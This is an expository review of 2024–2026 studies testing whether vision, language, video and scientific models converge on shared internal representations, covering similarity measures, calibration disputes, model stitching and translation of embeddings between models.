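One of the 2024 experiments did have an outside reference: CIELAB, a standard colour space that describes how different colours look to people. Huh and colleagues built three maps of colour, one from how often colours appear near each other in small photographs and two from language models' representations of 20 colour words. All three maps looked roughly like CIELAB, so the match is with human perception rather than the physics of light.

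### Video

Photographs and captions leave out movement. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 85 vision models and variants with a range of language models, 121 models in all. It mainly used 1,024 short videos, each with ten captions by different people. With one frame and one caption per video, the best image model scored about 0.21. VideoMAEv2, which learned from video without any text, had the highest score with one caption.

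Giving the same models more frames and captions raised the scores to nearly 0.4 in some cases. Zhu and colleagues fitted a formula to this effect:

score = S − (C_f / n_f^α + C_c / n_c^β)

Here n_f is the number of frames, n_c is the number of captions, and the other values are constants for each pair of models. For VideoMAEv2 and the language model Gemma 2, S is 0.41, C_f is 0.15, C_c is 0.13, α is 0.75 and β is 1.30. With 16 frames, the formula gives about 0.26 for one caption and 0.38 for ten. More frames and captions can never raise it above 0.41. So poor inputs explain a good deal of the low score from 2024, but even with better inputs, these models would score less than half of the value for perfect agreement.

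Among video models trained without text, those that agreed more with Gemma 2 were also better at recognising actions, estimating depth and tracking objects, but the link was weak for tracking single points. The models also handled the order of events poorly. For a caption saying that a red circle appears after a blue one, language models tended to place the caption with the colours swapped closest, even though it describes the opposite order. Many video models did worse than image models that Zhu and colleagues ran frame by frame.

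### Galaxies

Unlike captions, astronomy provides physical measurements to check the networks against. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of models, with roughly 10 million to 10 billion parameters, on images of galaxies from three telescope surveys and on spectra, which record a galaxy's light by wavelength. Few of the models were trained on much astronomy data.

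Borrell and colleagues trained linear probes on each model's representations of 45,000 galaxies to predict each galaxy's stellar mass, rate of star formation relative to that mass, and redshift, which indicates distance. Larger models gave better predictions (correlations of 0.51 and 0.59 for two telescopes).

Agreement grew less reliably with size. Borrell and colleagues compared successive model sizes within a family, and also compared one model's representations of the same galaxies in data from two instruments. Agreement by mKNN rose with size in 60 of 96 cases, against 48 expected by chance. Half of the exceptions came from DINOv3, where agreement rose in only 9 of 27 cases. PaliGemma, which combines an image network with a language model, was another exception. Its larger versions have a bigger language model but the same image network, and they predicted the galaxies' properties no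 better than the smaller ones.

Agreement tracked prediction quality more closely. The correlation between the two was about 0.7 within families for each survey, and about 0.45 across different designs. CKA showed no such trend in either case. Borrell and colleagues also removed the directions that encoded the three properties from 21 pairs of models. Agreement fell every time, whereas removing random directions did not lower it. This is better evidence for the endpoint than captions can provide, because it ties part of the agreement to facts that astronomers measured independently, but it covers only three properties.

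### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, given an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, built several for five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and handling a rope. Each model combined a different fixed vision network with a predictor of the same design, which learned to forecast the vision network's next output. They compared the predictors' internal activity with that of one reference model, chosen because it planned well.

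Over ten passes through the training data, predictors attached to two quite different vision transformers became more like the reference, but the predictor attached to a ResNet did not. When training continued for up to 50 passes, agreement levelled off or fluctuated.

Similarity was also partly independent of ability. In the maze, the ResNet model reached its goal 76% of the time and a model using a larger DINOv2 did so 72% of the time, yet the DINOv2 model was far more like the reference. The study is about growth during training, so it provides little evidence about model size. The predictors that became alike also had vision networks of the same general design, so the study can't show that learning to predict the same world is enough to make networks alike.

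### Molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models used in chemistry, materials science and biology. Some receive the positions of atoms in space. Others receive a molecule written as a string of characters (ethanol is CCO), the sequence or structure of a protein, or ordinary text.

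Models that read strings agreed noticeably with models that receive atomic positions, but less than models with the same kind of input agreed with each other. Agreement between protein-sequence and protein-structure models was nearly twice as high as the best case for small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors were more similar to the most accurate one. Small and large models within a family were very similar, so agreement seems to follow accuracy more than size.

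Training data probably accounts for some of this trend. On familiar materials, models trained on the same data agreed more than models that shared a design but were trained on different data. The most accurate model was trained partly on the dataset that Edamadaka and colleagues used to measure errors, so other models trained on that dataset should both make smaller errors on it and resemble the most accurate model. MACE-OFF was a clear exception to the trend. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but agreed only weakly with the other accurate models.

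On structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the materials models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information and had lost the same details of the larger molecules. Models with the same design now had the most similar representations, regardless of training data. High agreement on unfamiliar inputs can mean that networks share the same gaps, which is the opposite of what the endpoint predicts.

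## What kind of agreement grows with model size

Huh and colleagues based their claim about vision and language models mainly on how much the ten nearest neighbours of an image overlap with those of its caption, measured on 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. In 2026, four research groups repeated the comparison with other scores, other corrections or far more data, and reached different conclusions about what kind of agreement grows with model size. Much of the dispute is about how high two networks would score if they had nothing in common.

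### What unrelated networks score

Suppose a researcher shuffles the captions, so that each photograph gets the caption of another. Any agreement that remains comes from chance.

For mKNN, chance is easy to work out. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbours, and the language model now picks k of them with no connection to the k that the vision model picked. Each of the vision model's picks therefore has a k in n − 1 chance of being on the language model's list too:

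chance mKNN = k / (n − 1)

For one pair of layers in the 2024 experiment, this is about 0.01, whatever the size of the networks.

Chance CKA depends on the layers. Shi and colleagues give its average over all possible shuffles as

chance CKA = √(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

Here D is a layer's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which its activity varies. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances along the layer's main directions, then

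D = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

A layer that varies equally in 50 directions has an effective dimension of 50. A layer that varies in two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, has an effective dimension of 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

A vision layer with an effective dimension of 100 and a language layer with one of 400 would score about 0.20 even if they were unrelated, because the square root of 100 × 400 is 200, and the score is 200/1,023. A larger language model whose layer had an effective dimension of 900 would score 0.29 against the same vision layer, so CKA would rise with model size even though the representations were no more similar.

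The cause is a shortage of inputs. When a network's activity varies in many more directions than there are inputs, all the inputs end up about equally far from one another. Any two networks like this have nearly the same similarity matrix, whatever they represent. Gröger and colleagues prove, for idealised networks, that this happens even when there is a real relationship to measure. If the CKA between two networks would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, the score on a fixed set of inputs still approaches 1 as the networks get wider. Adding inputs lowers the chance score, which falls to 0.02 with 10,000 inputs in the example above.

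Depth adds another bias. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so many report the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. Two networks with 12 and 32 layers have 384 such pairs, and the highest of 384 chance scores is almost always above their average. The effect grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, and neighbouring layers are so similar that they hardly count as separate tries. But deeper networks are usually wider too, so both biases favour the larger model.

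### Correcting for chance by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by putting shuffled data through the same procedure that produces the score:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Set a threshold t that only about 5% of all these scores exceed.
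4. Report (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

A perfect score stays at 1, and unrelated networks nearly always score 0. When the researchers ran the procedure on random numbers instead of real network activity, it found a relationship in at most about 5% of cases, as intended.

They then calibrated the scores of 204 pairs, made up of 17 vision transformers and 12 language models from the three families in the 2024 experiment. For each measure, they calculated how closely the score followed the ranking of the language models by ability:

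| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw score | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKA over near neighbours only | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives most weight to inputs close together but still depends on how close they are. After calibration, it showed no agreement. They concluded that more capable networks agree more on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Video models gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, and mKNN rose with the ability of the language model only when the video model was one of the two largest.

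Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour. It barely weakens the 2024 experiment, because Huh and colleagues relied on mKNN and had found only a weak trend with CKA. It does count against the stronger claim that networks are approaching the same similarity matrix. But a correlation of 0.45 is not zero, and Gröger and colleagues say they found an absence of evidence for that claim, not proof that it is false.

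### Calibrating the highest of many scores

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration can remove the CKA trend, because the highest real score and the highest chance score need not come from the same layers. Chance CKA is highest where the effective dimension is largest, while real agreement may peak elsewhere in the network.

Suppose a small language model has a raw CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a raw CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.125 and about 0.08, so the larger model now scores lower. This correction is fair if the layers that scored 0.40 would reach 0.35 by chance, but too harsh if the 0.35 comes from other layers. Calibration cannot overcorrect mKNN in this way, because mKNN's chance level is the same for every layer.

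Shi and colleagues tested the idea on four families of language models. For each vision model, they ranked the language models in a family by size and by CKA and correlated the two rankings, then averaged the correlations:

| Family | Parameters | Trend in raw CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
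| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, each doubling of model size raised the raw score by 0.024 and the highest chance score by only 0.006, so the upward trend remained after calibration. Shi and colleagues then fixed the layers in advance, using the middle or last layer of each network. With these layers, calibration did not change the sign of the CKA trend in any family. They concluded that the question of global convergence is still open.

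Shi and colleagues had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend came out at −0.88, so the choice of when to take the maximum cannot be the whole explanation. They also predicted that calibration would weaken the Pythia trend, but it hardly did.

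A more worrying result is that the trends depend on how the data is prepared. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activity values before scaling each vector to the same length. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers, after subtracting the average chance score, were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Clipping affects mKNN as much as CKA, so this is a problem for everyone in the dispute.

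These are good reasons not to cite the loss of the CKA trend as evidence that agreement about the whole layout has stopped growing, but they are much weaker evidence that it does grow.

### The nearest 1% and the nearest 0.001%

Gröger and colleagues call ten neighbours out of 1,024 "local". In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue that this is quite coarse. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% or so of 1,024 inputs, but only 0.001% of a million.

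In a small set, a photograph of a car might have the same nearest neighbour in both networks because the set contains only one other vehicle. In a set of a million, the neighbours can differ and both be sensible. The vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as starting points and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger sets, up to a million Wikipedia pairs and 15 million pairs from the web. They used DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters. mKNN fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve photographs. With k = 1, mKNN fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

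Agreement between networks of the same modality did not collapse in this way. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest caption about 60% of the time, whether the set had a thousand captions or a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on the nearest photograph between 35% and 45% of the time. Koepke and colleagues also had Google's Gemini write new captions of around 500 words for a million photographs. With these captions, agreement between vision and language networks was higher but fell in much the same way as the set grew.

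The score between vision and language models held steady only when k, the number of neighbours, grew with the data, from 10 out of 1,024 to 10,000 out of a million. On the million pairs, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 at k = 10,000 but not at k = 10.

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, which is less than one in a million for a set of that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance is not enough to show that networks are converging on the same one. They also think Gröger and colleagues' two findings amount to one, because CKA and the overlap among the nearest 1% both reflect the same broad categories.

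To find where the agreement ends, they used ImageNet photographs with long generated captions, and compared each score between a vision model and a language model with the score between two vision models on the same photographs. CKA reached 83% to 92% of that level. Rank-based RSA, which takes account of the order of all the distances, reached only 51% to 58%. RSA was 0.75 when they kept just the three main directions of variation in each network, but fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Adding those directions also brought each network's similarities steadily closer to those of its own full representation, so the directions were not noise. Each network seems to organise the detail consistently, but differently from other networks.

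One of their results fits this account less well. Among photographs from the same ImageNet category, RSA between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, a larger share than for all photographs together. If vision and language models mainly disagreed about fine detail, the share should be smaller within a category. However, two vision models may agree less with each other within a category, which would make their level easier to approach.

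Shi and colleagues argue that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because the tenth neighbour gets closer to the input as the set grows, so the same k tests finer distinctions. They measured mKNN with k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each time the set quadrupled, the score between a typical vision model and language model fell by a little more than half. Between two vision models it fell by about a quarter, and between copies of Pythia trained from different seeds it hardly changed. A chance score would fall by three quarters. When k was the same fraction of the set, the scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other.

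The reply hardly rebuts Koepke and colleagues, who also attribute the fall to finer comparisons. Shi and colleagues' own figures confirm that agreement fades much faster between vision and language models than within one modality. The reply does establish that 0.135 and 0.008 measure agreement at two different levels of detail, so the second number does not show that the first was wrong. Shi and colleagues had also planned to predict the fall from the networks' distances, but dropped that test when their methods failed a preliminary check.

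### Newer models and captions that do not pair up

Huh and colleagues expected language models' agreement with vision models to keep rising as the language models improved. Koepke and colleagues examined this with 55 language models. They fitted a straight line to the original models' results, extended it, and tested whether newer and stronger models fell on it.

On tests of science questions, school mathematics, general knowledge and logic, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off, and the line's R² for the newer models was between −1.75 and −0.58. (An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative R² means predictions worse than giving every model the average.) Leaving out the models that developers had trained further to follow instructions or to reason gave a similar result. The line did better on HellaSwag, the test of everyday situations that Huh and colleagues used, with an R² of 0.30,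 and on predicting Wikipedia text, with an R² of 0.49. Koepke and colleagues point out that these two tests are close to what language models learn in their basic training, and that recent models have little room left to improve on them.

The inputs may partly explain the levelling off. The test used the original Wikipedia captions, which Koepke and colleagues found to limit agreement. Herbst and colleagues, by contrast, used careful descriptions and found a link with exam scores. Koepke and colleagues suspect that short captions also explain why agreement between language models and an audio model did not rise with ability. They compared every language model with versions of DINOv2, so they cannot say whether agreement would keep growing if vision models improved at the same time.

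Their other objection is that the 2024 experiment paired photographs and captions one-to-one, whereas in general many captions fit one photograph and many photographs fit one caption. Suppose a set contains twelve pictures that an image generator made from the prompt "a red bicycle against a wall". The nearest neighbours of any one picture will mostly be the other eleven. The prompt appears only once, so its nearest neighbours are other prompts, and the two lists of neighbours can't match even if both networks represent the bicycle well.

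Koepke and colleagues tested this with up to 12 generated images for each prompt and up to 11 generated captions for each photograph. mKNN fell as they added more, even when they counted a match with any image or caption from the same source. It did not fall when they merged the duplicates and let the size of each neighbourhood depend on distance. They treat the drop as a flaw in the measurement. mKNN can therefore understate agreement on realistic data, so the lower scores alone are not evidence against convergence.

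### Links that join the whole set

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. mKNN looks at the surroundings of each input and ignores the size of distances, while CKA looks at the whole set and depends on their size. The CKA trend could have weakened for either reason. To separate them, You and colleagues compared four scores:

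| | Which inputs are linked | Which are linked, and at what distance |
|---|---|---|
| Around each input | mKNN | mKNN, weighted by how well distances match |
| Across the whole set | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted in the same way |

A network's minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. The chance level is 2/n, or about 0.002, where n is the number of inputs.

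The comparison used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration as Gröger and colleagues. Every pair scored above chance on both mKNN and tree overlap, and both scores generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

For the weighted scores, each link that two networks shared counted according to

weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are the link's length in each network, after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is about 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when it is 0.1, and almost nothing when it is 0.01. A stricter tolerance always lowers the score, so the drop itself is not informative. The important result is that growth with model size also flattened as the tolerance tightened, for both neighbours and trees. Video and text models gave the same pattern in 143 further pairs.

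You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on the distances between inputs. Their conclusion about the whole set depends on whether a spanning tree captures global structure, and they acknowledge that the tree's individual links need not be long.

A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues show that these links make up most of the tree. For example, if five inputs lie at 0, 1, 2.5, 10 and 11.2 on a line, the tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 2.5, 2.5 to 10, and 10 to 11.2. Every link except the one from 2.5 to 10 joins an input to its nearest neighbour. Such links make up at least half of any tree, and about 85% of the links in the trees from the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied.

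About 88% of the links that a vision model and a language model shared were of this kind. The tree score is therefore mostly another version of mKNN with k = 1, which would also explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which bridge separate groups, matched more often than chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer. But the increase in these matches with model size was not statistically significant in the BLOOMZ family. So vision and language models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but it is unclear whether larger models share more of it.

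### What the four groups still dispute

All four groups accept that larger language models from the original families share more of the nearest 1% of neighbors with vision models, and this trend remains after calibration. It is harder to determine whether agreement about the whole layout also grows, because size, depth and width increase together in the families that Shi and colleagues tested. Separating their effects would require networks that differ in only one of these properties at a time, with a fixed choice of layers and a fixed method of preparing the activity.

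On the million Wikipedia pairs, Koepke and colleagues found that agreement grew with model size when measured over the nearest 1% of neighbours but not over the nearest 0.001%. It is also unclear where between these fractions the growth stops. Shi and colleagues propose measuring the trend at several of them, which would show whether larger models come to agree about close neighbours or only about broad categories.

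The groups also disagree about how much agreement counts as convergence. Gröger and colleagues consider shared neighbourhoods enough for a weaker form of the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues also require agreement on fine detail. They compare vision and language models to animals with different senses, using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick senses differences in temperature and a bat senses echoes, so their perceived worlds overlap only in part.

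Huh and colleagues had allowed for only partial overlap between vision and language models, because a caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows. If missing information were the only obstacle, longer captions should keep raising agreement. In Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, agreement stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and it remained well below the agreement between two vision models. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of network organise the same information differently. But even a 500-word caption leaves out much of a photograph, such as the exact position and texture of everything in it, so missing information could still account for part of the gap.

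## Whether one network can use another's representation

The four groups computed their scores from the distances within each network, without connecting the networks. A more demanding test is to feed one network's activity into another and see whether the second network still works.

One network may be unable to use another's representation even when the two representations match perfectly on a similarity score. In the earlier example, a unit with weights 2 and 5 received the activity (3, 1) and computed 11. A rotated copy of the network represents the same input as (−1, 3). CKA between the two networks' representations is 1, but the original unit would compute 2×(−1) + 5×3 = 13 from the rotated activity. The activity must be rotated back before the unit can use it.

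Conversely, strong random noise in one network can push CKA close to zero, even though a map that discards the noise recovers everything the other network needs.

One network can therefore use another's representation only through a map between them. A rotation preserves all distances, so it works only if the two spaces already have nearly the same shape. A general linear map can also stretch some directions and delete others, and a small neural network can make much more complex changes. Success with a more flexible map is weaker evidence that the two networks' representations are similar.

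### Stitching

Stitching joins the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver:

stitched output = B_late(s(A_early(x)))

Here A_early is the sender's first layers, B_late is the receiver's last layers and s is the connecting map. Researchers freeze both networks and train only s. If the stitched network is about as accurate as the receiver alone, they call the two networks compatible at that layer.

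Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trace the stitching method to a 2015 paper by Lenc and Vedaldi. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it to compare image networks that shared a design but differed in their random seeds or training. They restricted the stitch to a simple layer that mixes the features at each position in the image without moving information between positions. This layer joined good networks with little loss of accuracy, even when one had learned from labelled images and the other without labels. They argued that networks with very different internal representations would fail this test.

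A year later, in *Model Stitching* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues extended the method to layers of different shapes. They found that they could attach a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. Late layers of image networks are usually thought to have discarded much of the information that early layers work with, so either that view is wrong or stitching can join representations that are not really alike.

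Smith and colleagues tested the second possibility with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own background colour, so a network could identify the digit from its shape or its colour. One network learned to use only shape and another only colour. They stitched the colour network into the shape network. On images where colour and shape matched, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

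The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour with no digits, and trained and tested the stitch on such patches too. The receiver had been trained only on grey digits, which it classified correctly 99.0% of the time. The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy. The researchers also replaced the sender with random numbers, drawing one random vector for each of the ten classes and making 6,000 noisy copies of each. The stitch worked just as well.

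A linear map can turn any ten independent vectors into any other ten, just as it could swap the wolf and the car in the CCA example, and this helps explain these results. The sender produces ten clusters and the receiver's last layers take ten clusters as input, so the stitch only has to learn to map each of the sender's clusters to the right one of the receiver's. The labels used to train the stitch show which one is right.

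Smith and colleagues deliberately departed from normal practice by using plain patches and noise. Normally, the stitch handles the task that the receiver was trained for. So although their experiments are good evidence that a successful stitch doesn't prove shared information, they don't measure how often ordinary stitching results are misleading. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a map that would have worked.

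*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to what each network ignores. The colour network's output stays the same when the shape changes, and the shape network's output stays the same when the colour changes, but ordinary stitching does not test for this. The paper also describes problems with two ways of training the stitch. Training it to produce the right outputs is too lenient, because the stitch can exploit quirks in the receiver. Training it to reproduce the receiver's activity can be too strict, because this penalises differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the stitch so that the stitched network matches the receiver's activity in every layer from the stitch to the second-to-last.

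Another safeguard, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests, is to stitch from a network with random weights. The resulting accuracy measures what the stitch has learned by itself. The same paper proves that the similarity between two networks' matrices puts an upper limit on the error after stitching, so similarity scores carry some information about whether one network can use another's representation.

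### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

One way to stop the stitch from doing the work is to have no trained stitch at all. Moschella and colleagues proposed this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(aₘ)))

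Here f(x) is the network's activity vector for input x, and a₁ to aₘ are the anchors. Suppose a network represents an input as (3, 1) and two anchors as (1, 2) and (0, 1). The input's relative representation is its cosines with the two anchors, about (0.71, 0.32). In the rotated copy of the network, the input is (−1, 3) and the anchors are (−2, 1) and (−1, 0), which give the same two cosines. A layer trained on relative representations from the first network can therefore work with those from the second without further training.

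The method assumes that the networks' representations differ mainly by a rotation and by the lengths of their vectors. If one network stretches some directions more than others, the cosines change. The method also requires the same anchors in both networks, or anchors known to correspond, such as a sentence and its translation. Moschella and colleagues say that the method can use a correspondence only where one already exists, and that more research is needed on how the choice of anchors affects the amount of information in the result.

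### Translating between text models without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, asked whether a translator could work without anchors, a small set of known correspondences. They used text embedding models, which turn each passage into a single vector so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Search engines use these vectors to find relevant documents.

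They propose a stronger version of the platonic hypothesis. If networks have the same modality and training objective, but different data and designs, their representations should be similar enough for a translator to be learned from unpaired examples. Each translator, called vec2vec, is a neural network that converts vectors from two models into a shared space and back out again. It learned from a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. Training pushed it towards four goals:

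- The translated vectors should be hard to tell apart from real vectors of the target model. A second network learns to spot the difference, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector converted into the shared space and back to its own model should be unchanged.
- A vector translated to the other model and back should also be unchanged.
- The similarities between pairs of vectors should survive translation.

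Jha and colleagues tested the translators on new passages that both models had embedded. They counted a translation as correct if, of all the target model's vectors, the nearest was the one for the same passage. Five of their models process only text. Three of these are built on BERT, and their vectors match almost perfectly without any translation, presumably because they began training from the same BERT weights. The first three rows of the table therefore include only models built on different networks:

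| Test | Candidates | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| Passages like those in training | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| Text models translated into CLIP | 8,192 | 0% to 35% |
| CLIP translated into text models | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

The first row is impressive, since random guessing would be right about once in 8,000 tries. A standard matching method was right almost 0% of the time between unrelated text models, even though it had both models' vectors for the same passages. Smith and colleagues' objection also has less force here, because the translator trains without matched pairs and has to find the correspondence from the shapes of the two sets of vectors.

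The rest of the table shows how much the results depend on familiar material. The models may organise medical records differently, or the translator may have learned too little about that part of the space. Even the worst translator still did better than chance on the medical records, placing the right one about 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th by chance.

Training was also unreliable. For two related models, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed amount of training, but for two unrelated models only 3 of 15 did. Jha and colleagues therefore tried several random starts and reported the best. For one pair, accuracy fell from 92% with a million vectors from the source model to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. So the successful runs are strong evidence that text embedding models share a geometry, and the failed ones may be due more to the training method than to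 the models.

Companies store embeddings in databases, and someone who stole only the vectors could use this method to translate them into a known model's space and recover some of the content. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues extracted information about up to 80% of the emails in a sample.

### Matching pictures to words from distances alone

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried something similar between vision and language models. Suppose a vision model places cats and dogs 1 apart, dogs and aeroplanes 4 apart, and cats and aeroplanes 4.5 apart. A language model places three unlabelled words, u, v and w, so that u and v are 4.4 apart, u and w are 3.9 apart, and v and w are 1.1 apart. The closest pair, v and w, must be the cat and the dog, so u is "aeroplane". Cats are further than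 dogs from aeroplanes, and v is further than w from u, so v is "cat" and w is "dog".

Schnaus and colleagues averaged each vision model's vectors for the photographs in a category, and each language model's vectors for several phrases naming it. They then measured the distances between categories within each model and looked for the pairing of photographs with names that gave the smallest total difference between the two sets of distances. Ten categories have about 3.6 million possible pairings, few enough to check them all. The best vision model, DINOv2, matched 80% of the categories correctly on one set of photographs and 100% on another, compared with 10% expected by chance. A vision model's training method affected the result more than its size did.

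They also tested the method on unlabeled photographs. A standard algorithm sorted the photographs into ten groups by their vectors, and the matching method gave each group a name. The best combination named 51.1% of the photographs correctly. This is far worse than an ordinary classifier, but the method needed no captioned or labeled photographs.

Accuracy fell as Schnaus and colleagues added categories, and most of the good results involved fewer than 40. For the larger tests, they used the correct pairing to choose groups of categories on which the two models already agreed. These tests therefore show that such groups exist, but not that the method would work on categories chosen without the correct pairing.

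Finding the best pairing also becomes very slow. On a ten-category problem where the best pairing was entirely correct, several standard methods found only a fairly good pairing and matched between 18.5% and 38% of the categories correctly. Some problems have no unique answer. For example, if three categories are all the same distance apart, every pairing fits equally well.

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, made a similar comparison between human brains, using scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. They learned a separate representation for each person, then fitted rotations to translate one person's representation into another's, without using any photographs that both had seen. On 515 new photographs, a translated scan was closest to the other person's scan of the same photograph 78% of the time, compared with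 0.2% by chance. Rotations and other maps fitted on shared photographs reached about 88%. The fitting was sensitive to its starting point, so they produced ten candidate rotations for each pair and kept those that were consistent across people, meaning that translating from person A to B to C gave nearly the same result as translating straight from A to C.

### A fact moved from one language model to another

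These methods show that a representation can be translated, but not that a network could compute with the translation. In November 2026, Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford tested whether a network could do so in *Plato's Key*. Given the text "The capital of Germany is", a language model continues with "Berlin". Cheng and colleagues took another model's activity at the word "France", rotated and rescaled it, and put it in place of the first model's activity at "Germany". The first model's answer changed to "Paris".

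The experiment relies on a common account of how language models recall facts. Early and middle layers build a representation of the subject at its last token, and later layers use this representation, called a key, to look up the answer. Cheng and colleagues replaced only the key, so the receiving model still had to retrieve "Paris" from its own weights.

For a donor model A and a recipient model B, the map is

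ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

where z_A is the donor's key, ẑ_B is the translated key, and μ_A and μ_B are the average keys in each model. R is the rotation that best lines up the two models' keys for the same subjects, the same fit that gives Procrustes distance. The single number s matches the overall spread of the donor's keys to the recipient's. Nothing in the map is trained by trial and error, because R and s both come from a direct calculation.

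Cheng and colleagues tested 20 donor-recipient pairs drawn from 12 language models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and they tested each pair only on facts that both models could recall. They fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts, used other facts to choose which layers to connect, and measured success on subjects that they had not used in either step.

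The recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of swaps, ranging from 34% to 46% across pairs. When Cheng and colleagues inserted the recipient's own key for "France", the median was 55%. This is a fairer benchmark than 100%, since swapping a single key often fails even within one model, probably because other parts of the recipient still carry information about Germany. Random or shuffled rotations worked at most 2.2% of the time.

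More flexible maps rarely did better:

| Map | Better than the rotation | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map, rescaled afterwards | 4 pairs | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after equalising the variance in each direction | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Linear map | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with the scale that minimises error | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes, normally used to fit a rotation without paired examples | 0 | 4 | 16 |

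This is the best answer so far to the worry that the connecting map, rather than the networks' representations, produces the result. A rotation can't move ten clusters onto ten others unless the distances between them already match. Cheng and colleagues also fitted the map to the keys instead of the answers, and tested it on subjects that weren't used to fit it. If the map had been supplying the knowledge, the trained network should have had the advantage.

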